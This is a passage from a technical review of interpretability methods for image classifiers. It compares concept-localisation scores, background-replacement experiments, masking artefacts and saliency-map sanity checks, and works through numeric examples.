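A disc with a 20-pixel radius, centered in a 224-by-224-pixel image, illustrates how the measures differ. The table gives values for perfectly smooth shapes, so pixel counts in a real image would differ slightly.

| Marked region | IoU | Share inside the disc | Distances from disc to region | Distances from region to disc | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band from radius 17 to 23 | 0.21 | 46% | 5,145 | 622 | 5,767 |
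| Filled disc of radius 23 | 0.76 | 76% | 0 | 622 | 622 |
| Band from 20 to 23 | 0 | 0% | 8,378 | 622 | 9,000 |
| Band from 40 to 43 | 0 | 0% | 33,510 | 16,833 | 50,343 |
| Dot of radius 5 at the centre | 0.06 | 100% | 10,603 | 0 | 10,603 |

The first band follows the outline and extends three pixels on either side of it. Its IoU is low mainly because it misses the interior. The filled disc also extends three pixels past the outline, but its IoU is 0.76 because it covers the whole object.

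The share of marks inside the disc does not measure coverage. The dot gets 100% although it marks only a sixteenth of the disc. The first band's pixels outside the disc are on average only 1.5 pixels from it, but the band's score of 46% makes it look as if the unit mostly responds to the background.

D reflects how close those pixels are. Most of the first band's D comes from the empty interior, and only 11% comes from the spread past the outline. D also separates the band just outside the disc from the one 20 pixels away, while both overlap measures give both bands zero. But D does not distinguish inside from outside, so the band just outside the disc scores better than the dot at its centre, although only the dot is on the object.

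D also favours small components, because it sums distances without dividing by the number of pixels. The band from 20 to 23 lies wholly on the background, but its D for the background is about 3.2 million, since every distant background pixel adds to the sum. ECLAD would therefore match the band to the disc, which is the intended result for a halo. However, ECLAD would also match a round patch of background to the disc if the patch were the same size as the disc and centred 80 pixels from the disc's centre. The patch's D is about 152,000 for the disc and more than 3 million for the background.

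The researchers guard against such matches with a threshold on D. They call a cluster aligned only if its D is below this threshold and its closest component helps to distinguish the classes. Because D depends on size, any single threshold is stricter for large objects. Doubling the disc and the band in every dimension makes D eight times as large but leaves the IoU unchanged. The large B in the Big-Small dataset is 2.5 times as high as the small one, so the same relative error would make its D about 16 times as large.

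### What the comparison with ACE and ConceptSHAP measured

Representation correctness, one of two scores used to compare the methods across all networks, is the negative of the average D of the aligned clusters, so the best possible value is zero. ECLAD scored about as well as ACE and consistently better than ConceptSHAP. ACE did better for components with clear borders, such as the green B and the defects in photographs of leather. However, ACE takes its outlines from segments of the image rather than from the network's activations, so an accurate outline from ACE is little evidence of where the network responds.

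Components that a method misses also don't affect the score. ACE found nothing for the A in the ResNet-34 example, but this does not lower its representation correctness, because the average includes only aligned clusters.

Importance correctness is the average importance of the aligned clusters minus that of the other clusters, divided by the largest importance. For example, if two aligned clusters score 1 and 0.6 and the others score 0.1, the result is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. ECLAD did best on this measure, though Posada-Moreno and colleagues write in one place that it led in all experiments and in another that it led for most combinations of dataset and network. A cluster that includes the letter and its halo can still score well if D stays below the threshold. ECLAD's lead is therefore stronger evidence that it ranks clusters correctly than that it draws their borders accurately.

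### Replacing the distance score

*CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026), which shares two authors with ECLAD, extracts concepts from networks that classify time series, such as the vibrations of a machine part. It replaces the distance score with relevance mass accuracy, the share of a concept map's positive values that falls inside the component. This is much the same as the segmentation score that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used for probes. For a map with only zeros and ones, it is the share inside the disc in the table above.

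The first of their two reasons for the change is that the new measure works directly on maps with graded values, so thresholding can't remove a weaker response in the interior. If a unit's activation is 1 in the band from radius 17 to 23 and 0.5 in the rest of the disc, its relevance mass accuracy is 66%, compared with 46% for the band alone.

The other reason is that a network may use only part of a component. The networks trained on CO, for instance, can classify the letter from its right side alone. D would penalise a cluster on that side for every pixel of the letter it left out, while relevance mass accuracy would not. But relevance mass accuracy cannot distinguish a band just outside the disc from one far away, as the distance was meant to do, because it scores both as zero. Researchers who want to know about outlines would need to report both scores or measure the spread separately.

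Holzapfel and colleagues also object to using enlarged activation maps to locate concepts, as is done in ECLAD. A position in a feature map can respond to something elsewhere in its receptive field, but the enlarged map marks the position itself. Their method calculates how the concept's presence would change with each input value, so it marks the input that caused the response.

One of their tests hid square and triangular pulses in a noisy wave. A version of ECLAD for time series marked the whole square. CENDRe marked the same regions but gave more weight to the corners, where the signal jumps up or down. These jumps are the one-dimensional equivalent of edges, and on the pulse, the filter [-1, 0, 1] would respond only to them. This suggests that the network's "square" feature may consist largely of the square's edges.

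The version of ECLAD scored slightly higher on representation than the variants of CENDRe that choose the number of concepts automatically, and lower on importance. Holzapfel and colleagues think the network uses only part of the pulse, and that ECLAD's broader masks therefore match the known component better. This doesn't quite follow, because relevance mass accuracy does not reward covering more of the component. A mask concentrated at the ends of the pulse could score lower because it spills past them. Holzapfel and colleagues also gave ECLAD whichever number of clusters produced its best representation score, which probably helped it.

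### Small shapes inside larger ones

Synthetic images can also be used to test which parts of an image a concept probe relies on. *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2020) introduced SCDB, a set of 7,500 drawings modelled on photographs of skin lesions. Each drawing has a large shape on a black background, with smaller shapes such as stars and hexagons inside it. The smaller shapes are partly transparent and can overlap, and their combinations determine the class. For example, a hexagon together with a star indicates the first of two classes.

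They trained linear probes for ten small shapes and mapped the evidence for each in two ways. First, they slid a 30-pixel-wide black patch across the image in 10-pixel steps and recorded how the probe's score changed. Second, they kept the 10% of features that the probe weighted most heavily and calculated how sensitive those features were to each pixel. They then marked the top 2% of pixels in each map.

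With the best network, the patch method marked 68% of the pixels in the correct areas on average, compared with 38% and 36% for two versions of the sensitivity method. For most of the shapes that determined the class, it marked over 80% of the pixels. However, its average IoU was only 26%. A single map with 68% of the correct area marked and an IoU of 26% would have a marked region 2.3 times as large as the correct area, and only about 30% of the marked pixels would be in that area.

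Some of this excess comes from the method, because the patch is wide and the program marks 2% of the image no matter how small the shape is. Lucieri and colleagues themselves call IoU an imperfect measure for these maps.

SCDB also can't show whether a map stops at an object's outline, because its masks are the smallest circles that enclose the shapes. An equilateral triangle fills 41% of its circle, so a map that marked the triangle perfectly would have an IoU of 0.41, while one that spread over the whole circle would have an IoU of 1. The dataset is still good for checking whether a probe for "star" points to the star or to the hexagon beside it.

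In the paper's table, probes on VGG-16 recognised the shapes with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 81.1% on ResNet-50 and 72.8% on SE-ResNeXt-50, a more complex relative of ResNet. The maps located the shapes best on SE-ResNeXt-50 and worst on VGG-16. However, Lucieri and colleagues write that the probes were more accurate on the more complex networks, so the table or the text may contain an error. If the table is correct, the probes that recognised the shapes more accurately were worse at locating them.

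### From drawn shapes to photographs

Some of these findings should carry over to photographs because they depend on how the networks and methods work. Deep layers have coarse maps and large receptive fields whatever the images show, so clusters based on deep layers alone will probably have halos in photographs too. The number of clusters will still affect whether an outline gets its own cluster.

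The size of the spread is much less likely to carry over. Each letter dataset has only 400 images, 85% of which the researchers used for training, and the letters have sharp edges against a single texture. The letters also have little interior. Every pixel in the 40-pixel B is within 20 pixels of the outline, while each cell in VGG-16's deepest pooling layer is 32 pixels wide, so that layer can't separate a response to the outline from a response to the fill. Large solid shapes with equally exact masks would be a better test, since researchers could score the interior and the bands on either side of the outline separately.

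An exact mask also shows only what the experimenter drew. Posada-Moreno and colleagues assume that each network learned the intended features, but acknowledge that networks often take shortcuts. If a cluster doesn't match a letter, the method could therefore be wrong, or it could be showing accurately that the network uses something else. This problem is worse in photographs, which contain many more possible shortcuts.

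When the researchers applied ECLAD to photographs of metal castings, the most important cluster covered defects such as scratches and pinholes, with an importance score of 1. The second, at 0.49, followed the inner edges of well-made parts, and a background cluster scored 0. Edges are a sensible concept in their own right here, because deformed edges are one of the defects the network has to detect. But the researchers identified these clusters by eye and had no masks to check whether the edge cluster extended beyond the metal.

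Lucieri and colleagues had no masks for their photographs of faces either. The sensitivity maps for "lipstick" often marked the cheeks as well as the lips. The marks on the cheeks could be a response to the lips that spread outwards, or a response to other make-up, which people often wear with lipstick. In SCDB, a researcher could use a program to redraw the image without the star and check which marks remained. The same test on faces would need a second photograph of the same person wearing the same make-up but no lipstick.

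## Masking objects and replacing backgrounds

Researchers can redraw a synthetic image without one of its shapes. With photographs, they come closest to this by cutting an object out along its mask and pasting it onto a new background, or by covering either the object or its surroundings. These experiments can show what causes a response, because researchers choose what changes. But cutting and covering also create edges that were not in the original photograph.

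### Changing one side of an outline

A filter's response to an object's outline can depend on the pixels on both sides, so a new background can change the response while the object stays the same. In the eight-pixel row, the response of the filter [-1, 0, 1] halves when the background brightness is 0.5 and disappears when the background is as bright as the object. The averaging filter gives 1 in the object's interior whatever the background.

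If a unit responds less after the background is replaced, it may respond to contrast, or it may have been responding to something in the old background. A concept map's score can also fall because the new background contains something that activates the unit.

### Concept probes on new backgrounds

In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) tested how much concept probes depend on backgrounds. They used Net2Vec's weighted sums and averages of local concept embeddings, with 20 object categories from one dataset and 50 from another. They tested VGG-16 and the six networks that Mikriukov and colleagues had used earlier.

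Backgrounds were replaced with photographs of scenes, patchworks of eight irregular cells cut from such photographs, or pictures from an image generator. A background was rejected if a separate classifier's top five predictions for it included the object's class. This was meant to keep, for example, a second dog out of the background of a dog picture.

They then pasted objects onto ten kinds of scene and compared the IoU for each kind with the IoU on randomly chosen scenes. The table shows their results for Net2Vec probes in late layers, averaged over the 50 categories of the larger dataset.

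| Background | Average change in IoU | Category with the worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | −15% | Ballpoint pen (−32%) |
| Indoors | −8% | Yawl, a sailing boat (−21%) |
| Roads | −3% | Street sign (−10%) |
| Architecture | −3% | Boathouse (−15%) |
| Gardens | +2% | Carbonara (−7%) |
| Snow | +2% | Kuvasz, a white dog (−5%) |
| Water | +3% | Lemon (−2%) |
| Open land | +4% | Goldfish (−4%) |
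| Forest | +5% | Carbonara (−7%) |
| Fields | +5% | Lemon (−2%) |

These are relative changes. Net2Vec probes averaged an IoU of 0.45 in late layers, so a 15% fall would lower that to about 0.38.

The machinery pictures all show engine rooms, and Schwalbe and colleagues suggest that their rich texture makes them difficult. Engine rooms are also full of edges, so a probe that relies on edges might mark pipes and railings as part of the object. The scores can't confirm this, because IoU doesn't show where a probe's errors lie.

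Some effects depend on the object. In the smaller dataset, the score for cats rose by 8% indoors, while the score for cows fell by 19%. The score for potted plants fell by 17% in gardens, perhaps because gardens contain other plants that the mask does not cover. Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can miss such cases. They also warn that networks may detect wild animals less well on roads, but their evidence is thin. With Net2Vec, the change on roads was −0.9% for red foxes, −2.2% for elephants and +0.7% for wild boar.

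The researchers then trained new probes on objects with random backgrounds. These probes did clearly better than the earlier ones on random backgrounds and about as well on the original photographs. Using up to 32 new backgrounds per training picture worked no better than using one. Cows, dogs, dining tables, motorbikes and people were among the categories that improved most.

This training can remove bias that comes from the probe's training examples, but not bias in the network itself. In the earlier weighted-sum example, the probe subtracted a background unit, which canceled another unit's spread onto pixel 4, just outside the object. On a new background, the background unit is inactive, so the probe marks pixel 4 too. Training on random backgrounds would make the probe stop using the background unit, because it would no longer be reliable. But the other unit would still be active on pixel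 4, because training the probe doesn't change the network.

Schwalbe and colleagues treat a weakness that survives random training as a possible sign of bias in the network. The weakness could also occur because a background is hard for any linear probe or because the masks are wrong. They also found that probes for the same concept pointed in clearly different directions when their training backgrounds differed. A direction named "cow" therefore depends partly on the backgrounds in the pictures used to train the probe.

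### Backgrounds in shallow and deep networks

Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues tested whether deeper networks are better at separating objects from their backgrounds (*Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, 2020). They cut out objects from 27 categories and placed them on a plain white background, a typical scene or an unlikely one. They ran these pictures through seven ResNets with 6 to 152 layers, all trained to classify ordinary photographs.

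Every network recognised objects better on typical scenes than on unlikely ones, but the gap shrank with depth. The 6-layer network also did better on a typical scene than on a white background, so the scene must have helped it. Changing or removing the background affected the deepest networks much less.

The researchers then added noise to the object or the background. Noise on the object reduced accuracy modestly in typical scenes but severely in unlikely ones. Noise on an unlikely background improved accuracy, evidently because the background had been misleading.

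In another test, they slid a grey patch across each picture and measured how much the score for the correct class changed. In deeper networks, the score changed less when the patch covered the background. But it also changed less when the patch covered an object on a white background or in a typical scene, so the difference may be partly because deeper networks are more tolerant of grey patches in general.

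Finally, they trained networks of 6 to 34 layers from scratch on about 9,000 animal pictures, using either the whole pictures or only the cut-out animals. The 6-layer and 10-layer networks learned faster from the cut-outs. The advantage soon disappeared in deeper networks. Maps of the total activity in each layer suggested that networks trained on whole pictures gradually suppressed the background, though the maps come from one training run per depth.

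*Implicit scene segmentation in deeper convolutional neural networks*, an abstract of this work, calls the result implicit segmentation because no part of the network is designed specifically to find outlines. There is good evidence that the background affects the answers of deeper networks less, but this doesn't show that their responses stop at an object's outline. A network could be unaffected by the parts of a kitchen far from a kettle and still have activity just outside the kettle's outline.

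### Edges that the mask creates

Suppose the eight-pixel row shows a plain bright wall, with every pixel at 1. The filter [-1, 0, 1] gives zero everywhere. If a researcher blacks out the left half, the filter gives 1 at pixels 4 and 5, even though the blacked-out part was only blank wall.

Real networks can respond strongly to such edges. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out parts of a picture makes a network more likely to predict unrelated classes, an effect it calls missingness bias. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces one of its examples, in which ResNet-50 classifies a partly covered photograph of a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. The network was wrong whether the researchers covered the most important parts, the least important parts or a random selection.

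With vision transformers, researchers can avoid much of the problem by leaving out some of the patches. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of numbers, so researchers must fill the masked area with some values. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows pictures that transformers still classify correctly with patches removed, while ResNet-50 misclassifies the masked versions.

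Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much the pattern of a mask can reduce accuracy. They divided photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged from no squares covered to all of them, was 34% when they covered the most important squares first, but only 18% when they covered squares in random order.

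Covering the most important squares first was no worse than covering scattered squares, which suggests that the damage did not come only from losing parts of the object. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that important squares tend to lie together, while scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword. Scattered squares also have more exposed sides, so they create more edges.

### ACE and segments on a grey fill

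Artificial edges can also affect which concepts a method finds. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, one of the methods compared with ECLAD on the letter datasets. ACE takes 50 photographs of one class and divides each into about 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that some segments contain a texture and others part of an object or a whole one. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, ignoring its proportions, and fills the rest of the picture with uniform grey. It then runs these pictures through the network and clusters the responses.

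When ACE places a patch of fur from the middle of a dog on a grey background, the patch gains an outline that it didn't have in the photograph. The grey counts as zero for Inception-v3, the network in the study, but a filter that straddles the border still responds to the difference between fur and grey. Two segments could therefore end up in the same cluster partly because they have similar borders.

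Enlarging the segments causes another problem because it makes narrow strips wide and small curves large. A unit that responds to curves of a certain radius would therefore respond differently to an enlarged segment than to the original photograph. Enlarging also has some benefit, since ACE grouped two car windows as one concept although one was twice as big as the other.

Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six segments. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. This shows that the clusters look coherent to people, but not that the network grouped the segments by what is inside them.

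In another experiment, which gives better evidence about the network, they pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank picture. Inception-v3 classified more than 80% of these pictures correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. These pictures contain many artificial edges too, so such edges don't always prevent the network from recognizing what is inside them. The segments that worked included zebra skin and basketball jerseys, which both have distinctive patterns.

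### Masking every layer

Balasubramanian and Feizi also developed a way to run a convolutional network on only part of a picture, which they call layer masking. It sends a mask through the network together with the picture. The mask m is 1 where the picture is visible and 0 where it is hidden. A layer g with a kernel of width k turns the picture x and the mask m into

(g(Pad(x, m)), MaxPool(m))

Pad first sets the hidden values to zero. It then fills the hidden positions next to the visible region with the average of their visible neighbours, and repeats this k times, moving outwards. The layer runs as usual on the padded input. MaxPool uses a window of width k to make the new mask, so an output stays visible if at least one of its inputs was visible. The next layer repeats the procedure with the new values and mask.

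If the network ends by averaging each feature map, the method averages only the visible positions. Otherwise a small visible region would produce a weak response just because most of the map was empty.

In the wall example, with pixels 5 to 8 visible and a kernel three pixels wide, the padding fills pixels 2 to 4 with ones. The filter [-1, 0, 1] then gives zero at pixels 4 and 5. A jump remains between pixels 1 and 2, but the new mask hides the response there. The table compares the responses at pixels 4 and 5 for three pictures.

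| Picture | No mask | Left half black | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bright wall | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bright object on a black background | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bright object on a grey background | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

With the black fill, the response is 1, whatever the picture showed before. Layer masking removes the artificial edge, but it also removes the real outline.

The method helped ResNet-50 considerably. Accuracy stayed above 70% with half of the 16-pixel squares removed at random. The next table averages accuracy over all amounts of covered area, three removal orders and three ways of dividing the image.

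| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Black fill | 39% |
| Grey fill | 44% |
| Layer masking, but with zeros instead of neighbours' values | 45% |
| Layer masking in the first two groups of layers only | 51% |
| Full layer masking | 56% |

Masking every layer but leaving the hidden region at zero was barely better than a grey fill. Nearly all of the gain came from the padding, which is meant to remove the jump at the mask's border. Balasubramanian and Feizi had suspected that this jump activates edge filters, because the feature maps showed a bright line along the border when they used zeros. They also tried a method from image restoration that amplifies responses at the border. On random squares, that method averaged 19%, compared with 58% for layer masking. Both results fit their explanation well, but neither identifies which units caused the errors.

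The size of the problem depends on training. When random squares were masked, a ResNet-50 whose training had included pictures with grey patches averaged 72% accuracy with a grey fill and 61% with layer masking. A network can apparently learn to discount the edges of grey patches. This network still seemed to use the shape of the mask for some classes, such as sunglasses.

### What HU-MCD changed

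In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (CVPR 2025), Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues used layer masking instead of enlarging segments and filling around them with grey, as ACE does. Their method, HU-MCD, builds on *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023), which represents each concept by several directions in a layer instead of one. HU-MCD divides photographs into segments with the Segment Anything Model, which finds objects and their parts. It then runs each segment through ResNet-50 with layer masking and clusters the results.

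Padding can erase real outlines, as it does in the table above. If a segment fits a car tyre exactly, padding it with the tyre's own colour removes its round shape. HU-MCD therefore passes the whole picture through the first convolutional layer and applies the mask only afterwards. The first layer's kernels are 7 pixels wide, so they include a narrow band of the real surroundings and can respond to the tyre's true edge.

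The same band would be a problem for background segments. If a segment covers the road around a car, the band would include a few of the car's pixels and reveal its outline. On the assumption that most large segments are background, HU-MCD shrinks segments by the width of the kernel if they cover more than 25% of the picture.

This is a sensible compromise, but it means a concept's response still depends partly on what surrounds it. The edge of a black tyre looks different against a white car than against a black one. A "tyre" cluster from HU-MCD can therefore include the contrast between the tyre and the car.

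In one test, 41 people saw a highlighted region and chose which of five concepts it belonged to. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD. HU-MCD also ranked concepts by importance better, since removing concepts in its order reduced the network's accuracy fastest.

These gains can't all be due to the masking, because HU-MCD also produces cleaner segments than ACE and clusters them differently. Grobrügge and colleagues credit the Segment Anything Model for making HU-MCD's concepts easier to tell apart. Running HU-MCD with its own segments on a grey fill, instead of masking them, would show how much the masking contributed.

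### Separating a new edge from a missing object

A filter uses the same weights everywhere, so researchers could measure the effect of a mask's edge by moving the mask. Suppose a unit is active at a spot on the grass just beside a dog. The researcher covers the dog with a grey mask of exactly the same shape and records the response at that spot. She then moves the mask to an empty stretch of similar grass and records the response at the corresponding spot, with and without the mask. The numbers below are invented.

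| Place measured | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the dog | 10 | 6 |
| The corresponding place on empty grass | 2 | 6 |

On empty grass, the mask raises the response by 4 without hiding any object. If this effect adds to the effect of hiding the dog, removing the dog without creating an edge would have left a response of 2. The dog would then account for 8 of the 10, rather than the 4 suggested by the first row alone. The calculation works only if the two stretches of grass are similar, and the researcher should repeat it with several fill colours. Filling the gap with realistic grass from an image generator would avoid the grey edge, but Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that a generator may put back what the researcher removed, such as a dog's snout.

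In a related control for classification, they covered each object with a mask of exactly its shape, then cut the mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to opposite corners. The broken mask has the same area and colour but not the object's outline. It also leaves parts of the object visible, so the difference in accuracy between the intact and broken masks does not measure the effect of shape alone. Comparing this difference across fills is more useful, because every fill hides the same pixels.

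Layer masking had the lowest accuracy when the exact mask covered the object and the highest with the broken mask, so it revealed the least about the object through the mask's shape. With black and grey fills, ResNet-50 could often still identify masked sunglasses and obelisks, whose outlines are distinctive and whose real colours are close to the fill. With a black fill, it also often misclassified a masked prairie grouse as a black grouse.

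Experiments with pasted objects can control for the cut edges by pasting the object in every condition and changing only the background. *Noise or Signal* (2020) compared objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class with objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. Both sets have cut edges, so the difference in accuracy, between 6 and 22 percentage points in the paper's tests, is mainly due to the backgrounds. Schwalbe and colleagues' comparison also controls for cut edges, because the random scenes they used as a baseline had pasted objects too.

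The strength of a cut edge varies with the background. A white dog has a fainter outline on snow than in an engine room. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places objects on black, on white and on random noise with more coarse variation than fine, as in a photograph. If a unit's response stays the same on all three, it is unlikely to depend on the contrast at the outline. If the response changes, we at least know that the unit wasn't responding to another object, because these backgrounds contain none.

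With these controls, an experiment can show that the background is a cause of a response, but it may not be able to divide the response between the object and the background. When the filter [-1, 0, 1] gives 1 at the outline, making the background as bright as the object removes the whole response, and so does making the object as dark as the background. Each side seems to account for all of the response because the filter responds to the difference in brightness between them.

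## Attribution maps that resemble edge maps

An attribution map scores each pixel of a photograph by how much it contributed to the network's output. Researchers can make one without covering any of the photograph or creating new edges. These maps often show a crisp outline of the object, but a simple edge-detection program with no access to the network can produce much the same picture. So a crisp outline alone doesn't show that the network recognised the object by its outline.

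### Four ways to draw a map

The simplest attribution map is the gradient map. If S is the network's score for a class, each pixel x gets the value

∂S/∂x

which is how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Gradient times input multiplies this value by the pixel's own brightness, x × ∂S/∂x.

Suppose a network consists only of the filter [-1, 0, 1], a ReLU and a sum over all positions. On the eight-pixel row, the filter responds at pixels 4 and 5, so the score is 2. As in deconvolution, each response passes the filter's weights back to the three pixels the filter covered at that position. Adding the two sets of weights pixel by pixel gives the gradient.

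| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient map covers two pixels on each side of the outline. Gradient times input seems to fit the object better, but only because the background is black. If the object were black, the background white, and the filter reversed, gradient times input would highlight only background pixels.

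In ordinary backpropagation, the gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal coming back from the layer above to be positive, and otherwise replaces it with zero. This second condition, which comes from the deconvolution method of Zeiler and Fergus, discards the signals through which a unit would lower the class score.

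Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map Aₖ, which gives that map a single weight αₖ, and then computes

max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

at every position. For example, one unit has activations of 0, 2, 4 and 1 at four positions and a weight of 0.5, and another has 4, 2, 0 and 0 and a weight of −0.25. The sums are −1, 0.5, 2 and 0.5, and Grad-CAM replaces the −1 with zero. The program then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by the map from guided backpropagation.

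Two other methods refine the gradient map. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the photograph. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two.

### Maps of randomised networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps like these with the output of an edge detector and found some of them strikingly similar, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. An edge detector uses only the image, so the researchers wanted to know whether these maps depended on what the network had learned.

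In their first test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and redrew each map after every stage. Inception v3 took 17 stages. They also randomised each layer on its own, leaving the others as trained. In their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

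| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes substantially | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Object stays visible, signs change | Object stays visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Still marks most of the object |

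The researchers concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass their tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. In one example, they applied guided backpropagation to a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and to a copy of the network with random weights. The two maps were almost indistinguishable.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients are harder to judge. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomization fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but it stayed high when the researchers compared only absolute values. This is expected because both methods multiply the gradient by the image, so even if the gradient is pure noise, a black pixel gets zero and a bright one can get a large value. Someone looking at a heat map of absolute values would see the object whether or not the layers were randomized.

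Grad-CAM's result also depended on the similarity measure. Under the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed. SmoothGrad is also ambiguous. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* counts it as passing because its map changes a lot, but notes that the map ends up looking like the output of a noisy edge detector.

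### Edges from a single random filter

To find out where these outlines come from, Adebayo and colleagues examined an untrained network with a single random 3-by-3-pixel filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. All four methods they tried on it (the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) produced something like an edge map.

A one-dimensional version shows why. Suppose that the filter is [4, −6, 3], chosen arbitrarily. A pixel lies under the 4 when the filter is centred one pixel to its right, under the −6 when the filter is centred on it, and under the 3 when the filter is centred one pixel to its left. The gradient at pixel i is therefore

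4a(i+1) − 6a(i) + 3a(i−1)

where a is 1 if the ReLU lets the response at that position through and 0 if it does not. The table applies this to a long row with a grey background on the left and a bright object on the right.

| | Background | Last background pixel | First object pixel | Second object pixel | Rest of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Response before ReLU | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
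| Gradient | 1 | −3 | 7 | −2 | 1 |

In a flat region, the ReLU is in the same state at neighbouring positions, so the gradient is constant. At the edge, the ReLU blocks the response at one position, which changes the gradient for the three pixels that position covers. The formula contains the pattern of open and blocked ReLUs but no brightness values, so the flat parts of the object and background have the same gradient even though the object is twice as bright. If the object had a brightness of 0.6, the ReLU would block nothing and the gradient map would not show the edge.

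Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the same principle applies to networks with many layers. But the example shows that a method can pass their test and still draw edges. The gradient passes because its map changes when the weights change. A different random filter would give the edge pixels different values, but the map would still trace the edge.

### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

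Guided backpropagation fails for a more specific reason. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever class the researcher asks about.

The argument starts with a small patch y of the picture. A random filter w is as likely to respond positively to the patch as negatively, and the ReLU keeps only the positive responses. The filters that remain all point partly in the direction of y, while their other components vary at random and cancel out. If the filter's weights have a standard deviation of c, the average of w, counting blocked filters as zero, is

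(c / √(2π)) × y / |y|

which is the patch itself, rescaled. Guided backpropagation adds up these filters with positive weights only, so it reproduces the patch. The ordinary gradient also includes negative weights from the layer above, which in a random network are as common as positive ones, and the result is noise.

Suppose the patch has two pixels, (0, 1), and the network has four filters, (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). Two units share each filter, one with a weight of +1 in the class score and the other with −1. Only the first two filters respond positively to the patch. The ordinary gradient adds each of these two filters once and subtracts it once, giving (0, 0). Guided backpropagation keeps only the additions, giving (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2), which is twice the patch.

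The proof requires the number of filters to be large relative to the size of each filter. Convolutional layers meet this condition because their filters are small. Nie and colleagues tested guided backpropagation on a random network in which every unit was connected to the whole image, and with 4,096 units it produced noise. With 70,000 units and a smaller image, the result was still worse than with a convolutional network of 64 filters.

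Deconvolution behaves similarly in networks with max pooling, because the recorded pooling positions depend on the picture. This weakens some evidence from earlier sections, because Pospisil and colleagues used deconvolution to decide which parts of a photograph had activated a unit. Their tests with shapes don't have this problem.

In trained networks, the recovery is only partial. Patches without edges tend to produce no response in the first layer's edge filters, so they drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues compared guided backpropagation maps from a trained VGG-16 with the output of an edge detector that subtracts from each pixel the value of its left-hand neighbour. The results looked similar, except that guided backpropagation also removed some of the background.

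They then tested which layers shaped the map. With trained weights up to the start of the last group of convolutional layers and random weights after that, the map was almost the same as for the fully trained network, so the layers that turn features into class scores hardly influenced it. When the researchers slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat, the gradient map changed a lot but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. Across 10,000 photographs, switching from one class to another also changed the gradient map much more than the guided backpropagation map.

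Guided backpropagation depends on training, through the convolutional layers, but it reveals little about why the network predicted one class over another. Adebayo and colleagues' account is slightly different, in that the map hardly changes at any stage of randomisation. In Nie and colleagues' pictures, the map from a VGG-16 with random weights reproduces every fine detail, while the map from a trained one omits part of the scene.

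### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a random network and a trained one may produce similar maps because of the task rather than the method. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, a random network responds to the digit because the rest of the image is blank. A trained network should also respond to the digit, so similar maps would be correct. Most ImageNet photographs also have one main object near the centre.

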